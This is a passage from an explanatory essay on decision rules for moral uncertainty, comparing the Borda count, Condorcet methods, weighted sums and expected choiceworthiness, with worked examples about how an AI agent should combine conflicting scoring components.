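They also illustrate the difference between the two approaches with a tennis tournament. One player beats everybody, but always in a tiebreak. Another loses to that player by two points and beats everyone else easily. A Condorcet method picks the unbeaten player, while the Borda count picks the one who won more convincingly overall. MacAskill and colleagues do not think it is obvious who deserves to win, so they look for a more general argument.

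### When more credence makes things worse

One argument for the Borda count rests on a condition called Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory ranks x above y, and so does the agent. If the agent's credence in that theory goes up, and its credence in the others falls in proportion, the agent should still rank x above y. In *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill calls this condition the key reason to prefer the Borda count to other voting systems.

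Condorcet methods can violate it. In an example called Tactical Decisions, a military commander named Jane has to take aid through enemy territory and has four options:

- **Hospital.** Bomb an enemy hospital as a distraction, killing ten civilians. All the soldiers on both sides survive.
- **Factory.** Bomb an ammunition factory, killing ten engineers. Ninety of the hundred soldiers on each side survive.
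- **Proceed.** Go in moderately armed, with no earlier attack. Seventy-five soldiers on each side survive.
- **Heavy arms.** Go in heavily armed. Ninety-five of Jane's soldiers survive and none of the enemy's.

Jane has some credence in each of five moral views. She then hears new arguments for the strictest one, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 5/20.

| View | Before | After | Ranking |
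|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise all deaths | 5/16 | 5/20 | Hospital, factory, proceed, heavy arms |
| Ignore deaths of enemy soldiers | 3/16 | 3/20 | Heavy arms, hospital, factory, proceed |
| The same, but killing as a means is mildly worse | 3/16 | 3/20 | Heavy arms, hospital, proceed, factory |
| Never kill civilians as a means | 4/16 | 4/20 | Factory, proceed, heavy arms, hospital |
| Strict view: never kill civilians or engineers as a means | 1/16 | 5/20 | Proceed, heavy arms, factory, hospital |

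The next table gives the results under both rules, in sixteenths before the change and twentieths after it. An option gets one Borda point for each option ranked below it.

| Option | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after | Borda before | Borda after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 6 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Factory | 6 | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| Proceed | 8 | 4 | 19 | 31 |
| Heavy arms | 4 | 8 | 24 | 32 |

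Under Simpson–Kramer, Jane first chooses heavy arms and then, after becoming more convinced of the strict view, bombs the factory. The strict view ranks bombing the factory below heavy arms, so her new choice is worse according to the view she now finds more plausible. This happens because the strict view's top-ranked option is to proceed as she is. The extra credence increases the margin by which heavy arms loses to proceeding from 4 units out of 16 to 8 out of 20, but proceeding still does not win.

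Under the Borda count, Jane goes from bombing the hospital, the strict view's last choice, to heavy arms, its second. (One footnote in the book multiplies the strict view's new points by 4 instead of 5, which wrongly puts the factory ahead of proceeding, but heavy arms wins either way.)

The Borda count can never backfire in this way, and the reason is simple. Raising the credence in a theory T amounts to keeping a share k of the old credences and giving the remaining 1 − k to T. If x leads y by D points in total and by d points on T alone, its new lead is

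k × D + (1 − k) × d.

Both D and d are positive, so x stays ahead. The same proof works for any scoring rule, which gives each option a fixed number of points for its position in each ranking and adds them up. My Favourite Option is a scoring rule that gives points only for first place.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that the problem affects Condorcet methods in general. Two of the more sophisticated ones, the Schulze method and ranked pairs, also move Jane from heavy arms to the factory.

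The condition matters in practice for a machine because a developer who raises the weight on one component presumably wants decisions that the component ranks higher, and under a Condorcet method the change can instead produce a decision it ranks lower. This matters less if nobody will ever change the weights. It also cannot happen under Simpson–Kramer when there are only three options, as in the library fund case. Suppose a theory ranks x above y. If it ranks the third option above both, extra credence in the theory worsens x's result against the third option, but it worsens both of y's results by the same amount. If it does not rank the third option above x, both of x's results improve. Either way, x cannot fall behind y.

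The Borda count's guarantee also has a limit, because it assumes that the agent counts every component in a single vote. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent that merges some theories first:

- With credence 4/9, it accepts a theory that only ranks the options, as X, Y, Z.
- With credence 2/9, it accepts a theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0.
- With credence 3/9, it accepts a theory that scores them 0, 10 and 20 on the same scale.

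Combining the two scored theories by their expected scores gives the ranking Z, Y, X with a joint weight of 5/9, so Z wins the Borda count. If the agent abandons the theory that scores X at 20, its credences in the other two theories become 4/7 and 3/7, and X wins even though the abandoned theory ranked X first.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by counting all the theories in one step. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, objects that their complete account still violates Updating Consistency when the agent is also uncertain about facts. He still tentatively prefers to merge theories in stages, as the least bad way to handle theories that supply different kinds of information. If he is right, Updating Consistency is worth having but not important enough to settle the choice of rule alone.

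### How much second place is worth

Updating Consistency narrows the choice to scoring rules but doesn't determine the points. With three options, we can give first place 1 point, last place 0 and second place t points. The totals in the library fund case are then:

- A: 0.40 + 0.25t
- B: 0.35 + 0.40t
- C: 0.25 + 0.35t

A wins if t is below one third and B wins if it is above. My Favourite Option sets t at 0 and the Borda count sets it at one half. So whether the agent steals or breaks its promise depends on how much second place is worth, and none of the three rankings contains this information.

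The argument for setting t to one half comes from a condition called Cancellation, which says that all the options should tie if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose the agent is evenly split between a theory that ranks X, Y, Z and one that ranks Z, Y, X. Then X and Z each get half a point and Y gets t, so they tie only if t is one half. H. Peyton Young proved in 1974 that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that satisfies Cancellation for any number of options.

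One objection is that Y should win here because it is a compromise that neither theory ranks last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that favouring compromises is a form of risk aversion. They recommend risk neutrality when theories supply comparable scores, and think the same should hold for rankings. This dispute does not affect the result in the library fund case, because anyone who favours compromises would set t above one half, and B would win by more.

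Tarsney's deeper objection is that Borda treats ranks as amounts. An option ranked third from last gets twice as many points as one ranked second from last. In an election this can be a reasonable guess, because voters have strengths of preference that the ballots leave out, and equal steps may roughly match them on average. But a theory that only ranks options has no strengths of preference for the points to approximate.

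The guess can be poor even when there are underlying scores to estimate. In the running example, Borda places each component's second-ranked option 0.5 of the way from the bottom score to the top. The actual positions are 0.2 for B on welfare, 0.9 for C on rights, and 0.3 for A on promises.

Tarsney accepts that it is hard to show that the Borda count is arbitrary, because it has a better claim than its rivals to be the natural way of turning ranks into numbers. It never chooses an option that loses every pairwise vote, and it never ranks last an option that wins them all. Both facts follow from the table of margins, where the options' sums always add up to zero. An option with only positive margins has a sum above zero, so it cannot come last.

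The Borda count also satisfies a weaker version of IIA, proposed by the economist Eric Maskin. It allows the overall ranking of two options to depend on how each component orders them and how many other options that component places between them. Only welfare places B between A and C, so its preference for A counts double and contributes 0.80. Rights and promises together contribute 0.60 for C, so A ranks above C even though a majority prefers C.

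Maskin's condition does not always single out the Borda count. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) constructs rules for three candidates that meet this condition and other reasonable requirements but are far from Borda. It also identifies cases in which only Borda meets them. The case for equal steps therefore still rests largely on Cancellation.

### Extra copies and missing options

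Borda's violation of full IIA has serious consequences when somebody adds an option. In the earlier example, adding a wasteful copy of A switched the Borda winner from B to A, although no component changed its ranking of A and B. The copy gave A an extra point from every component but gave B one only from rights, the one component that ranks B above A.

Adding an exact copy of an option can also change which option wins. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who faces a trolley problem with five people on the track and can do nothing, flick the switch or push a large man in the way. Her credences are 0.40 in utilitarianism and 0.30 in each of two Kantian theories. Flicking the switch has the best Borda score, 0.50, against 0.40 for doing nothing. If she counts flicking the switch left and flicking it right as separate options, each still scores 0.50, but doing nothing rises to 0.60 and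 wins.

To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues introduce a measure that gives each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score on a theory is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If flicking the switch has size 1/3, flicking it left and flicking it right might each have size 1/6. The scores do not change when Sophie divides the option, so she flicks the switch.

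The measure solves the problem for exact copies but not for slightly worse ones. Suppose A, B and C each start with size 1/3, and the wasteful copy takes half of A's share. B's score stays at 0.07, but A's rises from 0.03 to 0.20 because every component now ranks A above something of size 1/6, so A wins again. The decision changes whenever the copy takes more than a tenth of A's share.

Someone also has to decide the sizes. Tarsney thinks it would be extremely difficult to define a principled, general measure that avoids wildly implausible practical results. If a system chooses among a few fixed actions, a designer could assign sizes and check the results. This is much harder if the system generates its own options, because it would need to judge how similar they are before it could vote on them.

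Simpson–Kramer handles the wasteful copy well, because the other options do exactly as well against the copy as against A, so adding it leaves every original option's worst defeat unchanged. Several copies that form a cycle among themselves can still harm an option's chances under Simpson–Kramer, but not under the Schulze method or ranked pairs. The copy also has no effect under My Favourite Option, since no component ranks it first.

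Removing an option is a problem for all three rules, as the last two columns show.

| Rule | A, B and C | Wasteful copy of A added | C removed | B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Option | A | A | A | C |
| Simpson–Kramer | A | A | A | C |
| Borda count | B | A | A | C |

Contraction Consistency requires that removing options the agent would not have chosen does not change its choice. The Borda count violates it when C is removed, because the agent spends the fund on medicine if building the library is an option, but steals if it isn't. The other two rules violate it when B is removed. In a cycle, every option loses to another. Whichever of the three a rule chooses, we can remove the option that the winner beats, and a majority vote between the remaining two will reverse the choice. Any rule that picks a single winner from the cycle and follows the majority when only two options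 remain therefore violates Contraction Consistency.

MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They doubt that money-pump arguments are cogent and cite work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. But a designer should still be careful, because a transitive ranking of one list of options does not protect an agent when the list keeps changing. In the simple money pump described earlier, every offer was a choice between two options. An agent that runs a new Borda count on each offer accepts all three trades and ends up with A and three fees to pay, just like an agent that uses majority voting.

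Calculating Borda scores once, over all conceivable options, and keeping them would satisfy Contraction Consistency, but MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this because nobody could work out where an option ranks among everything conceivable. A designer could instead fix a standard list of options for each class of decisions. If the scores for A, B and C are fixed in advance, the agent still prefers B to A after the library becomes unavailable. The drawbacks are that the agent then acts against a majority of 0.65 because of an option it can no longer choose, and that whoever wrote the list has influenced the result.

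### Leaving the choice open

Tarsney's alternative for theories that only rank options is a Condorcet method called the uncovered set. When there are no ties, one option covers another if it beats that option in a pairwise vote and beats everything that option beats. The rule permits every uncovered option.

In the library fund case, A beats B, but B beats C and A does not, so A does not cover B. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so it is permissible for the agent to steal, break its promise or build the library. Adding the wasteful copy of A makes no difference, because A covers the copy and still covers neither of the others.

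The rule also handles Tactical Decisions better than Simpson–Kramer does. At first it permits Jane to bomb the hospital, bomb the factory or use heavy arms. After her credence in the strict view rises, it no longer permits bombing the factory but permits her to proceed, the option the strict view ranks highest. That is an improvement by the strict view's standards, although the rule still permits bombing the hospital, which that view ranks lowest.

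The uncovered set doesn't treat ranks as amounts and needs no measure over options. However, it doesn't produce the complete ranking Arrow requires, and it violates IIA because whether A covers B can depend on C. It also doesn't choose among options in a cycle, which may accurately reflect how little information the rankings contain. But the agent still has to act, and a designer who breaks the tie with Borda or Simpson–Kramer brings back that rule's problems.

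### Which cost to accept

My Favourite Option is hard to justify for components that supply full rankings, since it ignores everything below first place, as the case of the judge showed. It makes much more sense for components that only classify options as permissible or impermissible. For these, Tarsney recommends choosing the option most likely to be permissible, because there is no further information to ignore.

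The Borda count suits an agent whose credences will change and whose options are few, clearly different and fixed in advance. A person weighing moral theories before an important decision may well be such an agent. The Borda count doesn't suit a system that ranks hundreds of generated responses, because many will be near-copies and the number of copies can decide the winner. It also works poorly if components learn to vote, since they can easily manipulate it.

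Simpson–Kramer, or a more sophisticated relative, is safer when the designer doesn't control the list of options and the weights are unlikely to change. But like every Condorcet method, it gives full control to any component with more than half of the credence. Suppose an agent has credence 0.51 in welfare and 0.49 in rights, with the rankings from the library fund case. Simpson–Kramer chooses A, which rights ranks last. The Borda count chooses B, with 1.49 points to A's 1.02, because B ranks first for rights and second for welfare. A designer who wants a large minority component to be able to block its worst outcome has a reason to accept Borda's sensitivity to copies.

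The uncovered set is most useful when someone or something else can make the final choice. A system that prepares decisions for a person could remove the covered options and show the rest. An agent acting alone could apply several rules and check whether they agree. In the judge case, Simpson–Kramer, Borda and the uncovered set all select a retrial, so the choice between them makes no difference. In the library fund case they disagree, and the designer should find out whether the components can supply more than a ranking before giving the agent access to the stranger's account.

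## Comparing strengths across components

In the library fund case, each component scores the options as well as ranking them, which gives the agent information that the ranking rules could not use. How much this helps depends on what the agent can compare. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*, Amartya Sen showed how different assumptions about comparability affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists. One of his results is that cardinal scores avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem only if the differences between scores are comparable from one component to another.

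### Why scores alone are not enough

For a rule that takes scores as input, we can adapt IIA to require that the overall ranking of two options depend only on the scores the components give those two. If the components' scales are not comparable, the ranking must also stay the same when we rescale any one component's scores alone.

The welfare component scores option A at 10 and option B at 2. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 turns these scores into 1 and 0. Similar rescaling gives scores of 1 and 0 for every component that ranks A above B, however wide its gap, and 0 and 1 for every component that ranks B above A. The rule can then depend only on how each component ranks the options, so Arrow's proof applies to it.

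Adding a third option, C, would restore some information. On welfare, B lies a fifth of the way up from C to A, and no rescaling changes that. IIA prevents the rule from using this fact to compare A with B, so methods that normalize scores have to give up IIA.

Alternatively, we can compare the components' scales directly. Each kind of comparison limits how far we can rescale the scores without changing anything that matters.

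| What the agent can compare across components | Rescaling that changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Each component has its own multiplier and its own constant |
| Differences | All components share a multiplier, but each has its own constant |
| Differences and levels | All components share a multiplier and a constant |

A weighted sum only requires that differences in score be comparable across components. Multiplying every component's scores by the same positive number multiplies all the gaps between the options' totals by that number, and adding a constant to one component's scores shifts every option's total by the same amount, so neither changes how the options rank.

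A weighted sum satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for scores. It gives every option a number whatever the scores are, and ranking options by these numbers always produces a complete and transitive order. If every component prefers one option to another, so does the sum, as Pareto requires. The ranking of two options depends only on their own scores, so independence holds too. No component is a dictator, even with more than half of the credence, because the others can outweigh it when they have enough at stake.

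If we assume for now that a point means the same on every scale, the credence-weighted totals in the library fund case are 5.65 for C, 4.75 for A and 4.30 for B, so the agent builds the library. A weighted majority of 0.75 ranked B above C, but B scores only 2 points higher on welfare and 1 point higher on rights, while C scores 10 points higher on promises. After weighting, B's advantages add up to 1.15 and C's to 2.50. If C scored 1 on rights instead of 9, each component's ranking would stay the same, but C's total would fall to 2.85 and A would win.

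### Harsanyi's theorem

There are other ways to combine comparable scores, such as adding their square roots. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that certain assumptions about rational choice leave only the weighted sum. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, apply his theorem to moral theories. It has three assumptions:

1. Each component ranks all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes and satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. A scoring function uᵢ therefore represents component i, which prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected score.
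2. The agent's own ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms, so a function U represents it.
3. If every component ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the agent.

It follows that

U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ,

where none of the weights c₁ to cₙ is negative.

The main step of a proof starts with two lotteries that have the same expected score on every component. The third assumption applies to them in both directions, so the agent is indifferent between them. U therefore depends only on the list of expected scores. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, the resulting lottery has the average of their expected scores on every component and, by the second assumption, the average of their U values. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. By the third assumption, we can choose weights that are not negative.

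Hänni and Popper conclude that any rational procedure for moral uncertainty must act as if it maximised such a sum, even if it never calculates one. But the theorem does not supply the weights. My Favourite Theory meets the requirement by giving one theory a weight of 1 and the rest 0. In the library fund case, each of A, B and C is best under some set of weights. The theorem constrains the agent only across several decisions, because the agent has to use the same weights in all of them. An agent that builds the library today and steals tomorrow, on the same scores and without having learned anything, violates the requirement.

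One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting either of the first two assumptions. The first excludes both theories that only rank options and many views that reproduce common-sense judgements about risk. The second excludes an agent that is itself averse to risk in ways that break the axioms. MacAskill and colleagues are open to Lara Buchak's theory, which allows this kind of risk aversion, but would apply it to moral uncertainty only if it is also correct for uncertainty about facts.

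The theorem doesn't show that a common unit exists, either. Doubling u₁ and halving c₁ leaves U unchanged, so each weight is meaningful only relative to the unit chosen for its component.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues fix the weights by using credences. Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in theory i, and let CWᵢ(x) be the choiceworthiness of option x on that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of x is

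p₁CW₁(x) + p₂CW₂(x) + … + pₙCWₙ(x),

and the agent should choose an option for which this is highest.

Their main argument is that moral uncertainty should work like any other uncertainty. Suppose Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat persons, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide what to eat.

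A person can assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π is necessary too, but anyone who has not worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

Hänni and Popper use an example to show how the rule differs from My Favourite Theory. Eating meat gives a person 10 units of pleasure and deprives an animal of 100. The person has 80 per cent credence that only human welfare counts and 20 per cent credence that animal welfare counts equally. Eating meat then has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10, and abstaining has 0. The person should therefore abstain, although eating meat is better on the more probable theory. This calculation treats a unit of human pleasure as equally important on both theories. If that unit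 were worth three times as much on the first theory, the expected choiceworthiness of eating meat would be +6.

The library fund case is just as sensitive to the choice of unit.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at face value | 4.75 | 4.30 | 5.65 |
| Welfare scores multiplied by 3 | 12.75 | 5.90 | 5.65 |
| Rights scores multiplied by 5 | 4.75 | 18.30 | 18.25 |

Welfare itself is the same in the first two rows, but the agent switches from building the library to taking the stranger's money. Multiplying the welfare scores by any number above 1.225 causes this switch, so an error of about a quarter in the exchange rate is enough to make the agent steal.

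An agent's choices do not reveal its credences and its units separately. Hänni and Popper point out that any positive weights can be interpreted as credences if we choose suitable units. For example, an agent that gave the original welfare, rights and promises scores weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would behave exactly like one that used the credences in the library fund case but first multiplied the welfare scores by 1.5, the rights scores by 0.57 and the promises scores by 0.8. This may make combining reward models simpler, since a developer can set one number for each component. But equal weights still set an exchange rate between the components, even if the developer chooses them to be neutral.

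### Whether a common unit exists

Edward Gracely, James Hudson, and Gustafsson and Torpman have argued that choiceworthiness is never comparable across moral theories. John Broome thinks it almost never is.

The sceptics' most general argument starts from the fact that each theory's unit is arbitrary. If a theory consists only of a ranking of gambles, nothing can settle how its unit compares with another theory's.

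The exchange rate between two moral theories can depend on the case used to set it. Utilitarianism gives every extra year of life the same value, while prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who have had less. Suppose a prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each would live 9 more years if someone saved her. On both theories, saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first, so one could set the exchange rate by assuming that saving one of them is worth the same amount on each theory. Utilitarianism puts that value at 9 and prioritarianism at √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit would equal nine utilitarian ones. If Annie and Betty were both 64, the prioritarian value would be √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit would equal about 16.5 utilitarian ones. Neither theory gives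 a reason to use one age rather than the other.

Brian Hedden describes a case in which the obvious way to compare total and average happiness gives an absurd result. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the agent should adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident that only the average matters.

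MacAskill and colleagues reply that such cases show at most that some comparisons fail. Other comparisons seem easy. If two versions of utilitarianism differ only over whether animals count, it is natural to say that saving a human life matters equally on both. People also say things like "Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong, but now she thinks it's outrageous", which compares Laura's old moral view with her new one. A sceptic could say that stealing has merely moved down Laura's ranking, but that would not explain why someone who doubts that animals have rights might still avoid chicken because so much would be at stake if they did.

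They also reject the complaint that one theory swamps another. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have swamped any calculation of the test's expected value, but nobody would infer that destroying the planet was less bad than it seemed. This example answers Hedden's charge of absurdity but doesn't show that his unit was the right one.

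### What could fix the unit

Several philosophers have tried to say what would make a comparison true.

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli looked for common ground between theories. On Sepielli's version, if the ratio between two differences is the same in two theories, the sizes of those differences are also the same. The example of Annie and Betty refutes this, because the ratio is the same in both theories at both ages, but the exchange rate changes. Sepielli gave up this account and suggested measuring choiceworthiness by how strongly the agent would be disposed to blame someone for an act. But a person may be too depressed by a demanding theory to blame anyone, and this has no bearing on how wrong an act is according to that theory.

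Tarsney compares moral theories by the kinds of reason they share. If one theory values pleasure and beauty, and another values beauty and knowledge, then other things being equal, beauty matters equally on both. But suppose one theory trades pleasure for knowledge at one to one, a second trades knowledge for beauty at one to one, and a third counts one unit of beauty as worth two of pleasure. These rates cannot all hold on one scale. Tarsney answers that a rational agent with these views must have some further belief that explains why one of the goods is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this assumes what he set out to show, since a sceptic denies that the agent needs any such belief.

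Stefan Riedener, following a suggestion by Ross, infers how strengths compare across theories from what an agent should do. Suppose an agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours A over B and 90 per cent in one that favours B over A. If it should nevertheless choose A, the difference between A and B must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. This method fits well with Harsanyi's theorem, because an agent whose choices satisfy the theorem's assumptions already has a weight for each theory, and dividing that weight by its credence in the theory gives the theory's unit. MacAskill and colleagues object that the method reverses the explanation. If someone with 20 per cent credence in a strong duty to help the poor ought to donate, that is because so much is at stake on that view. Their objection seems right about the explanation, and it also means that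 Riedener's method cannot help an agent that does not yet know what to do.

Their own account starts from pairs of theories that rank all options identically but differ in how much is at stake. Suppose Sophie believes that her family's welfare matters more than strangers' because of her relationships with her family. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. If she now thinks that relationships add no value, her family matters less than she thought. If she instead thinks that she has such a relationship with everyone, strangers matter more. Both views rank all options the same way, but more is at stake on the second.

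To explain how this is possible, MacAskill and colleagues compare choiceworthiness to mass. Some philosophers hold that mass is a property of the object itself, so everything in the universe could have been twice as massive even though no balance would show it. If options likewise have amounts of choiceworthiness, then theories can differ in the amounts they assign, and "utilitarianism" names a family of theories with different stakes. Choosing an exchange rate then means dividing one's credence among the members of each family, using the same sort of intuitions and arguments as in the rest of ethics.

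This explains how comparisons could be true, but it doesn't much help an agent find the true ones. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a point of welfare is worth half a point on the other two scales or two points. If the agent holds the other scales fixed, the average value of a welfare point is 1.25, and A beats C by 5.75 to 5.65. If it holds the welfare scale fixed instead, the average value of a point on the other scales is 1.25, and C beats A by 7.06 to 4.94. To choose between these calculations, the agent has to know whether it is unsure how much is at stake on welfare or on the other two components. Sophie may know this about her own change of mind. A designer who has inherited three scoring systems probably doesn't, and would do better to settle on one exchange rate and check the decisions it produces.

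### Fanaticism

Comparing strengths also lets a very improbable theory determine the agent's choice. Suppose the agent gives 0.1 per cent of its credence to a new theory on which building the library scores −10,000 and the other options score 0, and reduces its other credences in proportion. C's total falls to about −4.4, so the agent takes the stranger's money instead.

This is fanaticism, and infinite stakes make it worse. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which no consequences can justify a lie. If lying scores minus infinity on the absolutist theory, then lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, however small Doug's credence in that theory is.

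Ross suggested either accepting this result or giving such theories at most an infinitesimal credence, but MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. If Doug had zero credence in such a theory, no evidence could ever change his mind, and even an infinitesimal credence seems overconfident when serious philosophers have held the view. Accepting the result also fails, because Doug should have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong. Both options then have infinite terms in their sums, and an option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined when its sum includes both positive and negative infinities.

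They point out that tiny probabilities of infinite value cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is about facts, so the problem is not special to morality. They also suggest two ways to soften it. First, absolutism may only rank options, in which case the agent can use the Borda count. Second, Doug may be unsure how the theories' scales line up. He could think lying is equally bad on both, in which case a life is worth almost nothing under absolutism and far more is at stake under utilitarianism. In their figures, Doug should lie if his credence in this alignment is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. This second approach works only if the agent happens to have some credence in such an alignment.

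The result by Nick Beckstead that Newberry and Ord cite shows why a clean solution is unlikely. Start with an option that is certain to do some good. Now replace it with one that has 99 per cent of the probability of success but would do ten times as much good. This looks like an improvement, so make the same kind of replacement again. After 1,000 replacements, the chance of doing any good is about 1 in 23,000, and more replacements can make it as small as we like. The same argument works with theories that are each slightly less credible than the last but have much more at stake. An agent then has three possibilities:

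- It can accept that the last option is better than the first, which is fanatical.
- It can reject one of the replacements. It then holds that, beyond some point, no increase in the good is worth a slight loss of probability. Beckstead calls this timidity.
- It can approve every replacement but deny that the last option beats the first, which makes its preferences intransitive.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness leads to the first result if the scores have no cap and the second if they do, while the moral parliament leads to the third. MacAskill and colleagues note that a cap makes decisions depend oddly on facts about the past and leads to bizarre recommendations near the limit. For example, an agent close to its upper limit would refuse an almost certain and enormous improvement to avoid a tiny risk of losing what it already had.

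For a machine that makes ordinary decisions, capping the scores seems the least bad of these options. If the cap is far above anything the agent is likely to face, it will seldom affect a decision. Without a cap, a single badly calibrated component could control every decision. The cap needs to be high enough to distinguish between real disasters, because the agent will be indifferent between any two that fall beyond it.

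### Credences that depend on the option

The weighted sum satisfies Pareto because it applies the same weights to every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, consider an agent that adjusts its credences to circumstances, trusting a theory less when it depends on predictions the agent cannot make reliably. They prove that if this adjustment can differ between actions, a broad class of methods can violate weak Pareto by ranking one action above another even though every theory prefers the second.

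In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the room on the right contains an unconscious patient. The robot can fight the fire in only one room. It has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows established rules and calculates consequences only where no rule applies.

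For each room, the robot multiplies its credence in each theory by a reliability factor, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The factor is 0.1 wherever a theory relies on the robot's predictions. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving people in danger, so it needs no prediction for the room on the right and gets a factor of 1 there.

| | Left: score | Left: adjusted credence | Right: score | Right: adjusted credence |
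|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories score the left room higher, but the robot goes right. With the original credences, left would have won by 2.20 to 1.20.

The theorem covers any method for which changing the credences separately for each action can make it favour one action over another, provided that some theory scores the first action higher than some theory scores the second. Expected choiceworthiness meets this condition. The adjustment must also be able to produce any set of credences, as multiplying by reliability factors can. Taking the lowest of the credence and the factors, then rescaling, gives the same result.

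Szabo and Modgil do not think the violation is a mistake. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a larger share of male applicants than female applicants, although women did better department by department. The overall gap arose because more women had applied to departments that were hard to get into. In the robot's case, the left room gets most of its weight from the theory with low scores, and the right room gets most from the theory with high scores.

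Using different credences for each action also has a weakness. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores makes them 1 and 0. The gap between the rooms is unchanged, but left now wins by 1 to 0. The method therefore has to compare levels across theories as well as differences, which is a stronger requirement than the one the sceptics already resisted.

The robot's doubt is about whether the blockade will last, so it could adjust the scores rather than its credences. If the blockade might end soon, saving the insulin has a lower expected value on both theories. Two-level utilitarianism might then score the left room below 3, and the theories would no longer agree. The robot could still save the patient without going against every theory it believes.

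An agent can safely change its credences when it learns something about morality. Hänni and Popper extend their analysis to an agent that consults its intuitions over time. Each theory assigns probabilities to the intuitions the agent might have about a moral question, and the agent multiplies the theory's initial weight by the probability that theory assigned to the intuitions the agent actually had. Suppose the agent comes to feel that taking the stranger's money would be wrong, and that welfare had assigned this intuition a probability of 0.5, rights 1 and promises 0.8. The weights become 0.27, 0.47 and 0.27 after rounding, and the library scores highest with 6.87, against 5.20 for B and 3.47 for A. The new weights apply to all three options, so Pareto still holds.

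Even if an agent uses one set of weights for all the options in a decision, it can still choose badly if those weights change between decisions for no good reason. Suppose it puts 0.8 of the weight on welfare and 0.2 on rights, and accepts a plan that raises welfare by 1 point and lowers rights by 3. In the next decision, it swaps the weights and accepts a plan that raises rights by 1 point and lowers welfare by 3. Each plan has a weighted gain of 0.2 when the agent accepts it, but together they lower both welfare and rights by 2 points.

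### Options with no exact exchange rate

So far the agent has either had an exchange rate or been unsure of it, but there may be no exact rate that is correct. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Neither choice seemed better, but they did not seem equally good either, because a slight improvement to one would not have settled the matter, as it would have if they were equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

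Wang argues that AI agents built to optimise cannot recognise this situation. Adding the objectives together with fixed weights always gives a winner or an exact tie. The usual alternative is to list the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. But an option can be on this list and still be clearly worse than another. For example, if eating cake is one of the objectives, then eating a piece of cake and preventing the Holocaust are both Pareto optimal. In the library fund case, A, B and C are all on the list.

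Wang treats language models separately, arguing that they play the part of someone making a choice and do not weigh objectives of their own. That is debatable for models that carry out long tasks by themselves, but the argument about weighted sums does not depend on it. Self-driving cars are a clearer example. Their planning software adds up safety, comfort and progress using weights that engineers tune in test scenarios, and nobody claims those weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

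Wang proposes a remedy but has not tested it. The agent is given several scoring models with slightly different weights, and it prefers one option to another only if that option scores higher in every model. Suppose any multiplier from 1 to 1.5 is acceptable for the welfare scores. C's total is always 5.65, while A's ranges from 4.75 to 6.75 and B's from 4.30 to 4.70. C scores higher than B in every model, so the agent can rule out spending the library fund on medicine. A scores higher than C in some models and lower in others, and this would still be true if A's total were raised by 0.1. The agent therefore recognises that the choice between stealing and building the library is hard.

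Under this method the ranking is transitive but incomplete, so the agent gives up one of Arrow's conditions. Each model can veto a preference, like a member of an oligarchy, but the designer decides which models to include. The agent also needs protection against a series of trades that leaves it worse off, because it could swap C for A and then A for a slightly worse version of C without making a swap that every model ranks as worse.

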